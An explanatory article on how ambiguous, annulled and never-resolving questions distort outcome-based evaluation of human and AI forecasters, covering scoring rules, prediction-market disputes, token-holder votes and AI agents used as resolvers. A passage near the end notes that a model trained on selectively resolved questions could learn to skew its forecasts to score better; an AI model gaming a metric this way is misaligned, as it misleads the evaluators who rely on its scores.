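# Ambiguous, annulled and never-resolving questions in outcome-based evaluation

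## How outcomes score a prediction, and how a question can end without one

Outcome-based evaluation tests a forecaster, human or machine, by comparing its predictions with what later happens. The forecaster states the probability that an event will occur, and once the outcome is known, a formula computes a score from the probability and the outcome. Meteorologists devised the first such formulas around 1950. Political forecasting tournaments later adopted them, and AI researchers now use them to grade language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

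Most tests of AI systems rely on an answer key written by someone who knows the answers. No expert can write such a key for next year's election. One substitute is a judge, often a second language model, that reads a prediction and rates it. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, object that such a judge works from the same information as the predictor and can pass its own biases on. They prefer to wait until the event has either happened or failed to happen. A resolver (the person, panel, vote or AI system that declares the answer) can then consult evidence that did not exist when the predictor made its prediction.

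Waiting for outcomes also helps when testing AI. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, so a model may have seen an ordinary exam's questions and answers during training. An event that has not happened yet cannot be in the training data, which is one reason *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) used 464 questions from a forecasting tournament to compare models with skilled humans.

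A prediction can be scored only if its question gets an answer. Turtel and colleagues discarded every example that their resolver, a language model, could not settle with high confidence. Other evaluators do much the same, so any published score covers only the questions that received an answer.

### The life of a question

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people post probabilities for future events. *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* is a typical binary question on the site, with the answers Yes and No, and 293 people forecast on it. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems.

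A forecasting question usually begins as something vaguer, such as whether AI is getting good at research mathematics, and the drafter has to turn it into a claim a stranger could check. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which runs a yearly contest with Metaculus, gives an example. "Will Congress do a good job?" is useless. Asking whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on December 1, 2026 is better, and also naming the poll tracker and the update that will decide the answer is better still. Any registered Metaculus user can propose a question, and moderators choose among the proposals and edit them.

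The drafter then writes the resolution criteria, the rules for deciding which events count as which answer. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract. For example, Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) is about an exam for AI systems called Humanity's Last Exam. Its criteria specify the organisation whose figures count, the column to use on that organisation's online dashboard, and the hour of the day when someone will read it.

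Forecasters may revise their forecasts at any time between a question's open and close dates. Under the FrontierMath question, one participant cited a recent result of 49% as a reason to go higher, and another guessed that about a tenth of the problems contained errors, a reason to go lower. Metaculus averages each person's score over the whole period, and if an event settles the question early, the remaining days count as zero. This rule annoys people who were right, but Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains why it exists. A question such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can end early only with a Yes. Without the zeros, a forecaster could score better by predicting a near-certain Yes at the start and lowering the forecast towards the end.

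Finally comes resolution. On Metaculus only administrators can declare the answer, and they resolved the FrontierMath question No.

AI systems can now handle the whole sequence, from writing questions to resolving them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to draft "proto-questions" from news articles and company forecasts, add criteria, and discard the weak ones. The agents wrote the questions in the days around October 1, 2025. Models forecast from evidence the researchers had gathered in late October, and in mid-January 2026 a panel of agents searched the web for the answers. A human expert who resolved 100 of the questions by hand, with some AI help, took an average of 13 minutes per question.

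### Two scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared difference, (q − y)², between the stated probability q and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave the FrontierMath question 10% just before it closed would score 0.01, and one who gave it 60% would score 0.36. Answering 50% to every question scores exactly 0.25. Turtel and colleagues started from Qwen3-32B, an open language model that scored 0.247 on 293 Metaculus questions, only slightly better than that. After they trained it on resolved events, it scored 0.179.

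The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The 10% forecast gave No a 90% probability, so its penalty is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The 60% forecast gave No a 40% probability, so its penalty is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

Scoring conventions vary, which matters when comparing published figures. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, report that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Metaculus omits the minus sign from the logarithmic score, so higher is better, and rescales the result. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, notes that actual tournaments double the squared error.

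Both rules are proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution she believes in, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a score that forecasters could not game by misreporting their beliefs, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general idea, in 1956.

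Some plausible rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster's score were the probability she gave to the right answer. Metaculus gives the example of predicting whether a fair die will land on six. The honest answer, 17%, scores 0.72 on average, while a dishonest answer of 5% scores 0.80, so forecasters under that rule would learn to exaggerate.

The table below shows the penalties that a forecaster receives under the two proper rules if she believes an event has an 80% chance. The averages use her 80% as the probability of the event.

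| Stated probability | Brier, if Yes | Brier, if No | Brier, average | Log, if Yes | Log, if No | Log, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.170 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.526 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.160 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.170 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.545 |
| 99% | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.196 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.929 |

Honesty wins in both average columns: 0.160 against 0.170 for the Brier score if she inflates her forecast to 90%, and 0.500 against 0.545 for the logarithmic score. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why. If the true probability is p, the forecaster pays (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. Aldous rearranges the average into

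p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

No forecaster can reduce the first term, which comes from chance. The second term is the forecaster's error, and it is zero only when q equals p.

The rules differ in how they penalize extreme forecasts that turn out wrong. A Brier score never exceeds 1, however wrong the forecast, but the logarithmic penalty is unbounded. It is 4.6 for putting 99% on the wrong answer, 6.9 for 99.9%, and infinite for complete certainty. Metaculus therefore limits binary forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

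### Why a track record needs many questions

A proper scoring rule guarantees only that forecasting the true probability gives the best score on average. Bosse and colleagues note that the ideal answer to a forecasting question is a probability, but the evaluator sees only whether the event happened. Suppose an event's true chance is 70%. A forecast of 60% has an expected Brier score only 0.01 worse than a forecast of 70%, while the 70% forecast itself scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. An evaluator therefore has to average scores over many questions to detect the 0.01 difference.

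Telling skill from luck takes more questions than most people would guess. Aldous imagines a tournament of 100 questions, each with a true probability of one half. A perfect forecaster scores 25.0. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random expects a worse score, 26, but with a standard deviation of 0.98 still beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. In a simulated field of 300 contestants, with skill ranging from perfect to poor, the most likely winner ranked around 100th in true ability, and the very best never won. The model treats contestants' errors as independent. Aldous concedes this is unrealistic, because real forecasters read the same news and tend to err together.

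Nikos Bosse (2023), in *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, tested whether an evaluator can tell a perfect forecaster from a single noisy one. With 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, a standard significance test detected the difference less than half the time. FutureSearch, the company behind the automated questions of 2025, says in *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* that separating a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions. Losing questions therefore makes forecasters harder to tell apart, even when the losses are random. When the losses are not random, the average score can also be misleading, a problem known as selection bias.

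### Five exits from the scored set

A judgment about the future can go unscored because nobody could turn it into a precise enough question. A question that does get asked can also go unscored if people dispute the answer, the resolver closes it as ambiguous or annulled, the condition it depends on is never met, or the answer comes too late or not at all.

Questions that are too imprecise leave little trace because they are never published. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and "Will AI companies behave responsibly next year?" would have the same problem. The usual remedy is a measurable stand-in, but Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* warns that a specification can be misaligned with what the asker cares about. An approval rating is easy to check, but it is not the same thing as Congress doing a good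 job. Metaculus' *Question writing* also says that moderators reject a question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* objected that many people would not bother to ask questions at all if every site demanded such precision. Bosse and colleagues' agents produced 14,073 candidate questions, of which 1,499 remained after filtering, though the filters also removed duplicates and low-quality questions.

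Disputes begin when a question has closed, or is about to, and people read its criteria differently. A user of Manifold, a prediction market where traders bet play money, asked in *Before 2028, will any AI model achieve the same or greater benchmarks* whether some model would match the scores of OpenAI's o3 while using at most a million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per question. The user wanted to test for efficiency, since o3 had apparently used billions of tokens per task. But that figure turned out to come from running o3 many times on each problem, so o3 itself might already qualify. The user considered cancelling the question, then resolved it Yes because anything else "would feel unfair to the holders". The question stayed in the scored set because of one person's sense of fairness, and another resolver could reasonably have cancelled it.

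When a resolver throws out a question, Metaculus distinguishes two cases. A question resolves as Ambiguous when it is unclear what happened, because reports conflict, the available material doesn't contain the answer, or the expected data source has vanished. For example, a question about whether a company had trained a model above a certain size by June would be Ambiguous if the company said nothing and outside estimates disagreed. A question is annulled when it is clear what happened but the question itself is unclear. Its criteria may not cover what happened, or events may have overturned an assumption behind them. Metaculus also annuls questions that have a clear route to Yes but none to No, because they can realistically end only in Yes or without a score, which gives forecasters a bad incentive.

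Ambiguous and annulled questions receive no score, and forecasting on them stops. Metaculus called both cases Ambiguous until it introduced annulment in April 2023, so its older records mix them. Its FAQ still includes a question that resolved Ambiguous, on whether, before 2026, Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations. The feature already existed when the question opened, but the question's author didn't know that. Because it was clear what Facebook had done, annulment seems the better fit under the present definitions.

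Bosse and colleagues put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at roughly 8%. Administrators can also annul one part of a question and resolve the rest. In the Metaculus question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which covered the period before September 2026, they annulled the part on FrontierMath's hardest tier and gave ordinary numerical answers for three other benchmarks.

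Even a perfectly drafted question goes unscored if it depends on a condition that isn't met. Suppose someone makes two forecasts of tomorrow's weather, one in case it rains today and one in case it stays dry. If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the "dry" forecast and scores only the other. On the same site, 357 people have forecast how many months will pass between the first weak AGI (a modest version of artificial general intelligence) and the first superintelligent AI. If weak AGI never arrives, there will be no date to count from, and none of them will get a score.

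The simplest reason a prediction goes unscored is that the outcome comes too late. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe the gold standard as asking a forecaster unresolved questions, waiting, and then scoring the answers, but the wait can last months or years. About 1,900 people have forecast on Metaculus when the first general AI system will be announced. A language model can answer the same question today, but its developer may well have retired it before anyone can grade the answer. Some outcomes can never be scored. A forecaster who gives human extinction by 2100 a high probability can lose points if humanity survives, but if it doesn't, nobody will be left to record the score.

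## Why resolution criteria fail and who settles the dispute

Whoever writes resolution criteria has to foresee every way an event could turn out. Metaculus acknowledges that most questions, even very well-crafted ones, don't meet this standard, and that meeting it is harder for questions about the more distant future. When something unforeseen happens, somebody has to decide what the criteria mean, and every forecaster's score depends on that decision.

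### How criteria fail

Sometimes nobody can establish what happened, a situation Metaculus calls "no clear consensus". One case arose from the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. Kalshi and Polymarket, prediction markets where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, both offered contracts on who would perform. During headliner Bad Bunny's set, the rapper Cardi B danced on a porch with several other celebrities. Cohen (2026) reported in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo* that it was unclear whether she was also singing along. Traders had put more than $47.3 million into Kalshi's market on the show's performers and more than $10 million into Polymarket's.

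Kalshi's criteria made matters worse. As reproduced in the newsletter post *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* (2026), they gave dancing as an example of performing in one clause, but later listed dancing "without singing/playing instruments" among the things that did not count. Cardi B had plainly performed under the first clause, but under the second the answer depended on whether she sang, which viewers could not tell from the broadcast. According to CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets* (2026), a Kalshi spokesperson maintained that the rules were clear and only the singing was in doubt, but that is hard to reconcile with the two clauses.

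Kalshi suspended trading and invoked a rule that allowed it to settle at the last traded price, which gave Yes holders 26 cents per contract and No holders 74 cents. *It's Not on the House*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, notes that traders received these amounts whatever they had paid. One Yes holder, who got $1,300 instead of $5,000, complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator of such markets.

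Polymarket's criteria required only that Cardi B perform "live and in person". At some point the company added a note that taking part without singing would count, and Front Office Sports' *Cardi B Is Cautionary Tale for Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that some traders accused it of adding the note after the show. The contract resolved Yes, and other traders disputed the resolution. A forecaster who gave the event a 26% chance would have a Brier score of 0.55 if the answer was Yes, 0.07 if it was No, and no score if an evaluator treated Kalshi's split payment as an annulment.

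More often the facts are clear but the question's text does not cover them. Metaculus calls such questions underspecified. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a contract that paid out only on a "permanent" peace. The negotiators reached an interim agreement, and traders disagreed about whether it was permanent enough. An interim agreement is not an unusual result of peace talks, so a careful drafter could have said how to treat one.

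Other questions fail because events overturn an assumption that the author may not have noticed making. The question about Facebook's news feed, for example, was written on the false assumption that a feature did not exist. Metaculus mentions another common assumption, that an organisation will provide information about an event, and this one cost some Polymarket traders a lot of money in June 2026. Polymarket had a contract on whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 11:59 p.m. New York time on May 31. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) reports that Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31, its first sale since 2022, but filed the disclosure with the American securities regulator on June 1, after the cutoff.

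Alexander Osipovich reported what happened next in a June 2026 Wall Street Journal article, which Mint republished. Polymarket keeps trading open while users dispute an outcome, so people could still buy the contract that morning. Hunter Guo, a 20-year-old student in London, saw the disclosure and bought thousands of Yes contracts. Polymarket then explained in a note of "additional context" that the disclosure had come too late to count. Guo's contracts became worthless within seconds, and he lost $35,000. In all, 1,838 accounts had bet $3.8 million on a sale by May 31.

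A question can also depend on a source that stops publishing. This happened to one of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated in the autumn of 2025, when a US government shutdown halted the data collection it relied on. Two others named sources that had never published the required figures.

When a source disappears, Metaculus administrators try to find a functional equivalent, unless the question's author has ruled that out. Whether an equivalent is acceptable depends on what the author wanted to know. A question about how many COVID-19 deaths the US health authorities will report may be about the deaths themselves, with the official count as an approximation, in which case another good count could replace it. A question about how many Electoral College votes a candidate wins is only about that body's decision. Metaculus admits that authors often leave it unclear which kind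 of question they are asking.

### The letter or the intent

Both sides in the Strategy dispute thought they were following the rules. Guo argued that only the date of the sale mattered, not "whether the world discovered it by May 31". Some crypto firms agreed with him, and Galaxy Digital called Polymarket's handling a "debacle". The traders who defended Polymarket pointed out that it had declined before to consider information that came out after a cutoff. They also argued that if late information counted, some bets might never be finally settled.

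In January 2026, American special forces raided Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and killed 75 people. Quartz (2026) reported that traders had wagered more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would "invade" Venezuela during the year, most of it on contracts with a January 31 deadline. The raid fit the everyday meaning of the word, but Polymarket's rules defined an invasion as a military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Some traders saw that intention in President Trump's announcement that the United States would "run" the country. Polymarket answered that his remark alone did not turn a "snatch-and-extract mission" into an invasion, and the odds fell below 5%.

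Slashdot's *Polymarket Refuses To Pay Bets That US Would 'Invade' Venezuela* quotes a Financial Times report that the company would pay only if American forces took control of Venezuelan territory. The contract was less strict, requiring only an offensive intended to take control. So even a resolver who cites the contract's wording can end up applying a slightly different test.

Metaculus makes the best case for resolving questions by their literal wording. Forecasters agree to the criteria when they take part, as they would to a contract. If two people read a question carefully and reach different reasonable interpretations, one of them will get a poor score through no fault of her own, whichever interpretation the resolver picks. The forecasts are also less useful while the question is open, because averaging 80% from people with one event in mind and 20% from people with another doesn't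 give the probability of any event. Metaculus therefore resolves by the written text whenever it can, and background information on the question page cannot override the criteria.

The case for resolving questions by their intent is that people ask them to learn something. A commenter under *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* observed that it is not uncommon for Metaculus questions to resolve against a fairly clear answer because of what most people would call a technicality. Anyone who later looks up the record will learn the wrong thing. The asker also learns less from the misaligned criteria that Rethink Priorities warns of, even if everyone forecasts well. Someone who wanted to know whether Strategy would abandon its policy of never selling bitcoin got a No from Polymarket in the same week that the company sold.

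Nobody applies resolution criteria completely literally. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030. An uncharitable reader could say the answer has been yes since 1945, but everyone understands that the question is about the next detonation.

People disagree about which wordings are clear, which undermines the compromise of following the wording when it is clear and the intent when it isn't. Guo and veteran traders both thought his contract needed no interpretation, but they reached opposite answers because the traders knew how Polymarket had settled earlier disputes. This seems to me a strong reason for an evaluation to follow the literal wording.

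Like Guo, a language model that receives only the question's text has no access to the author's intentions or to a platform's unwritten precedents. If the resolver relies on either, the model's score partly reflects information it could not have had.

### Staff and resolution councils

Metaculus staff resolve its questions, and question authors may not write criteria that give that power to themselves or other community members. A forecaster who spots a problem in the criteria can alert the administrators in a comment. The administrators may then clarify the text while the question is still open, usually if it opened recently, if its criteria contradict each other, or if they can add detail without changing the meaning much. In other cases, a clarification could hurt forecasters who had read the criteria differently, so the administrators may prefer to annul the question.

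Metaculus demands stronger evidence from someone who objects only after a question has closed, which discourages forecasters from keeping quiet about a flaw until they know whether it helps them. Administrators can also correct a resolution that later proves wrong. This process is quick and fairly consistent, and because Metaculus is not a market, its staff hold no contracts that pay out on their decisions. But they rule on questions that the platform itself approved and edited.

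Metaculus uses a resolution council for the few questions it thinks might rank in the top 1% by impact. The council is a person or group, named in the criteria, who will choose the answer that best fits the question. If a member is unavailable at resolution, Metaculus may appoint a replacement. A council makes an ambiguous resolution less likely because the criteria no longer have to cover every case, but forecasters have to predict the council's judgment as well as the event. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a question such as whether an AI system counts as generally intelligent, because any checkable definition would leave out much of what people care about.

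### Exchanges that clarify their own contracts

A forecasting site can leave a question unscored, but an exchange holds its traders' money and has to pay it out to someone. Its staff are therefore under pressure to find an answer where Metaculus might annul. At Kalshi, a "markets team" of lawyers, former traders and market experts decides. The team can split the money, as it did in a market about Cardi B, or issue a clarification while people are still trading.

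Osipovich describes contracts that Kalshi offered after Maduro's capture on who would "officially lead" Venezuela on June 1. For months most traders favoured Delcy Rodríguez, the interim president, over Maduro, who was in jail in New York. On April 15 Kalshi announced that if the contracts expired that day, Maduro would win, because Venezuelan state institutions still recognised him as the constitutional president. After this clarification, the price of Maduro contracts jumped and the price of Rodríguez contracts collapsed.

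A month earlier, a user called lk6969 had written on Kalshi's public forum about finding "a serious mispricing opportunity", and the next day had pointed out the ambiguity to a member of staff. Kalshi replies that users cannot profit from such reports because they can't predict the clarification. This is only partly convincing, because a trader who holds cheap contracts on an unlikely reading has little to lose from a review and much to gain, so the chance of a favourable decision may be enough to make a report worthwhile.

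Clarifications also make forecasters harder to compare. Someone who gave Rodríguez 90% in March and someone who gave her 10% in late April were, in effect, answering different questions, and only the second had been told which question the exchange would settle. An evaluator who uses forecasts from such a market needs to know when the exchange changed or explained the criteria, as well as how the contract ended.

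In June 2026 the CFTC proposed new rules for prediction markets and listed "settlement ambiguity" among the possible reasons for prohibiting a contract.

### Votes by token holders

Polymarket clarifies contracts too, but it leaves disputes to UMA, a separate service whose digital tokens carry voting rights. First, someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, a sum of money they lose if the answer proves wrong. Other users then have about two hours to challenge the proposal by putting up a bond of their own. If nobody challenges it, the proposal becomes the answer without a vote.

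Users twice proposed resolving the Strategy contract as No, other users challenged both proposals, and the matter went to a vote over 48 to 96 hours. According to Crypto Valley Journal, voters could choose No if they thought the announcement had to come before the deadline, Yes if they thought the sale itself was enough, or "Too Early" if they found the rules too vague. Token holders argue over such cases on Discord, a chat platform, where traders can submit evidence. Each vote then counts in proportion to the number of tokens behind it.

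UMA fines voters who end up in the minority, on the theory that this pushes them towards the correct answer. This works if each voter expects the others to get it right. But a voter who expects the majority to be wrong loses money by voting against it. The safest course is to guess how the largest holders will vote and vote the same way.

In most disputes, the ten largest wallets accounted for more than half of those holders' votes, according to blockchain records that Osipovich and Sam Kessler analysed for a Wall Street Journal investigation of May 2026, republished by Mint. Over the previous year, the reporters could link at least 60% of active voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome, which UMA's rules do not prevent.

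A Polymarket spokeswoman replied that only 0.2% of the platform's contracts go to a UMA vote, and that the system spreads authority rather than giving it to one decision maker. The low percentage suggests that disputes are rare, but it doesn't show whether the votes are fair. It is also an average over all contracts, including those that leave little room for argument, such as who wins a football game. The rate is probably higher for questions about wars, diplomacy or politics. By May 2026, users had already disputed more than 1,150 bets that year, more than in all of 2025.

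The Journal's reporters counted conflicts of interest, not wrong answers, and a voter with a stake may hold too few tokens to affect the result. A spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and blamed the complaints on traders who had lost money. In one dispute over whether Israel's truce with the Lebanese government counted as a ceasefire with Hezbollah, voters cast 87% of the tokens for Yes, a margin that one small voter with a bet could not have produced. One trader who had read the rules carefully and bet on No still thinks the vote was wrong.

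A voter who goes by "Scout" admitted to the Journal that he routinely bet on disputes while helping to decide them, but argued that this made him more careful. Voters with nothing at stake, he said, spend five minutes at most on the research. He may be right about the effort, but a financial stake gives voters a reason to look for the best arguments for the side they bet on, whether or not it is correct. UMA.rocks, a group that pools its members' votes, had dismissed him from its voting committee in April over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denies.

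Polymarket's own employees settled disputes until early 2022, when the company reached a settlement with the CFTC and began to use UMA. Polymarket has occasionally overruled UMA since, and critics such as the investor Nic Carter want it to settle disputes itself again. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that a rebuilt system will instead be able to draw answers from UMA, the data service Chainlink and other sources, with a tentative start date of November 2 for new markets. Automatic data feeds should help with contracts on prices or scores, but will be of little use for deciding what counts as an invasion.

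### AI resolvers

Having people resolve a large set of questions may take too long. Bosse and colleagues measured 13 minutes per question, so their 1,499 questions would have taken one expert about 325 hours. They used AI agents instead and then checked how well the agents did.

Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web independently. Two had identical instructions and the third had different ones. If all three gave the same answer, it stood. If they didn't, a fourth agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, decided. The three disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. When two of the three agreed, the fourth agent chose their answer 74% of the time. In total, 436 questions resolved Yes, 1,058 resolved No, and the system annulled 5.

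The researchers then hired an expert forecaster to resolve a random 100 of the questions by hand, and found four errors in the system's answers. The system had answered Yes to one question that the expert resolved No, and No to another that the expert resolved Yes. The other two errors were among the three questions the expert annulled. The system had annulled only one of those and answered the other two.

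All five of the system's annulments came from Opus 4.5, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled nothing. Bosse and colleagues trace this to Gemini's tendency to accept search result snippets at face value, without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. An agent that works this way will nearly always find something that looks like an answer, so it will rarely conclude that there isn't one.

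One question that shows the difference between the models was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from a road safety programme on its website between October 15 and December 31. The resolvers worked in January, when the current page could not be used to confirm what had been there in December. Depending on its instructions, Opus 4.5 either recognised that it could not verify the answer or found copies of the page from the right period in an internet archive. Gemini looked at the current page, saw a "last updated" date inside the window, and gave an answer.

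The system's design made this habit more harmful, because Opus 4.5 saw only the 131 questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed. The Gemini agents, which never annulled a question, decided the other 1,368 themselves, so none of those were annulled. Adding more copies of Gemini would not have helped much, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The two agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other 70 times, while each disagreed with the third about 100 times.

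Events that did not happen caused a different problem, and it was a large one because about 70% of the questions resolved No. To answer No, a resolver usually has to rely on finding no report that the event occurred. A lack of reports is good evidence for an event that would make headlines everywhere. The researchers point out that everyone would have heard if the United States had attacked Greenland. A lack of reports is poor evidence for obscure events, such as whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list under particular executive orders. The Gemini agents found no search results suggesting it had, and got the answer wrong.

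A little probability shows how much this depends on publicity. Let p be the chance that the event happened, before any search, and r the chance that a search would find a report if it had. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the event happened anyway is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)].

Suppose p is 30%, close to the share of these questions that resolved Yes. If a search would find 99% of such events (r = 99%), the chance of a wrong No is only 0.4%. If it would find 30% of them, the chance is 23%. A more diligent resolver can raise r by going to the original records, but the agents in this test struggled with search forms, pages that load data only after a click, and long PDF documents, which is where obscure facts tend to be.

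From the sample of 100, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the resolver gets 4.9% of answers wrong and that 3.9% of the questions deserve annulment. Both figures include a small-sample correction, which adds one imaginary case that counts toward the rate and one that doesn't, so three annulments in 100 become four in 102. At a rate of 3.9%, about 58 of the full 1,499 questions would deserve annulment, but the system annulled 5. Even at 1.1%, the bottom of the researchers' 95% interval, about 16 would deserve it. An AI resolver's annulment count is therefore a poor guide to how many of its questions were sound.

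The researchers compare their 3.9% with the historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus and claim in their abstract to have done better than the human-run site. Three annulments are too few to support that claim, because their interval of 1.1% to 8.4% includes the Metaculus figure. The comparison also favours the generated questions because they all resolved within about three months, whereas some Metaculus questions stay open for years, which leaves more time for an assumption to fail. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the generated questions marked 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and unlikely to resolve successfully.

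FutureSearch built the system, ran the test and hired the expert whose answers served as the standard. The expert also used AI assistance, with careful checks on its output. If there is information that language models all fail to find, such as a sanctions notice, the expert may have missed it too, in which case the true error rate would be higher than 4.9%.

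## What annulled and wrongly resolved questions do to scores

An annulled question adds nothing to anyone's score. If annulment has nothing to do with the answer, its only harm is to shrink the sample. If a resolver threw out a random tenth of the questions, the rest would have about the same mix of Yes and No answers, and forecasters would still score best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

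One answer can lead to annulment more easily than the other. Take a question on whether an AI system will cause a "serious accident" by December. If nothing happens, the question clearly resolves No. If something happens, people may disagree about whether it was serious or whether the AI caused it, and the resolver may annul the question.

### When annulment depends on the answer

Let p be the true probability of Yes. Let a1 be the chance that the resolver annuls the question if the true answer is Yes, and a0 the chance if it is No. A forecaster who reports q pays the Brier penalty (1 − q)² only if the answer is Yes and the question survives, and q² only if the answer is No and the question survives. Her expected penalty is

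p(1 − a1)(1 − q)² + (1 − p)(1 − a0)q².

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the report with the lowest expected penalty:

q = p(1 − a1) / [p(1 − a1) + (1 − p)(1 − a0)].

The logarithmic score gives the same formula, which is the probability of Yes given that the question gets a score. If a1 and a0 are equal, they cancel and the best report is p.

Suppose p is 30%, and the resolver annuls 40% of the questions whose answer is Yes but only 5% of those whose answer is No. Out of 1,000 questions, 300 would be Yes and 700 No. The resolver annuls 120 of the Yes questions and 35 of the No questions, which leaves 180 and 665. Yes makes up 180 of the 845 that remain, or about 21%. A forecaster who reports 21% beats one who reports 30% by an average of 0.0076 per scored question, although 30% is the correct probability.

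The most extreme case is a question that can only end in Yes or annulment. One example is whether an AI model contains a backdoor (a secret trigger that changes its behaviour), if the criteria don't say when to stop looking. The question resolves Yes if somebody finds a backdoor, but nobody can show that there isn't one. Here a0 is 1, and the best report is 100% however small p is. A forecaster who thinks a backdoor very unlikely should still enter 99.9%, the highest probability that Metaculus accepts, because she will get an excellent score if somebody finds one and no score otherwise. Metaculus annuls such questions altogether because of this "bad incentive". Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* leaves markets that "could only ever resolve one way" unranked.

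Something close to this still happened on Manifold during the 2024 US presidential election, according to a commenter on *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, an essay by a Manifold user called dreev. (N/A is Manifold's name for annulment.) After Joe Biden withdrew, Kamala Harris couldn't be added to one market on the winner because of its format. The moderators eventually decided to annul the market only if Harris won. If Donald Trump had a 50% chance of winning, Harris 49% and everyone else 1%, the right price for Trump after that decision was 50/51, or about 98%.

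The moderators changed the market's title to match, so attentive traders knew what they were betting on. An annulment rule that everyone knows in advance just changes the question, sometimes for the better. Another exchange under the essay concerns a horse that dropped out on the morning of the 2023 Kentucky Derby. Suppose a horse has a 20% chance of dropping out and a 25% chance of winning if it runs, so its overall chance of winning is 20%. Horse racing usually voids bets on a horse that doesn't start, and under that rule the formula gives 25%. This suits bettors, who want to know which horse is fastest.

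Unannounced annulments are more troublesome. As a rule of thumb, dreev suggests that annulment may be the fairest choice if the ambiguity was equally likely to arise under each answer, which is the condition that a1 equals a0. A resolver can rarely check this from a single case, since she sees only what happened.

It is unclear how much human forecasters exploit the difference. A commenter under *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* says Metaculus users have become quite good at spotting questions that are likely to resolve ambiguously. To gain from this, they would also have to know which answer makes ambiguity more likely. A language model could learn the pattern without anyone intending it. Turtel and colleagues trained their model only on questions that a resolver could settle with high confidence. If Yes answers are harder to settle, such training pushes a model's forecasts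 below the true probabilities and improves its scores on questions filtered the same way.

### How annulments can reverse a ranking

Annulments can also change who comes out ahead. Suppose forecasters A and B answer the same 100 questions and the resolver annuls 8 of them, which is close to the historical annulment rate on Metaculus. On the 92 scored questions, A's average Brier score is 0.015 better than B's. On each of the annulled questions, A forecast 80% and B forecast 60%.

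If all 8 unscored questions would have resolved No, A would have scored 0.64 on each and B 0.36, a total difference of 8 × 0.28 = 2.24 in B's favour. A's total lead on the scored questions is 92 × 0.015 = 1.38, so B would have led by 0.86/100, or about 0.009, over all 100 questions. If all 8 would have resolved Yes, A's lead would have grown to about 0.023. B would have led overall if at least six of the 8 had resolved No.

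An evaluator who doesn't know the missing answers can still report that A's lead on the full set lies between −0.009 and 0.023. She finds these bounds by filling in each missing answer first in the way that most favours A, then in the way that most favours B. The bounds require no assumption about why the outcomes are missing. Presenting 0.015 as A's lead on all 100 questions would assume that A also led by 0.015 on the questions nobody could score.

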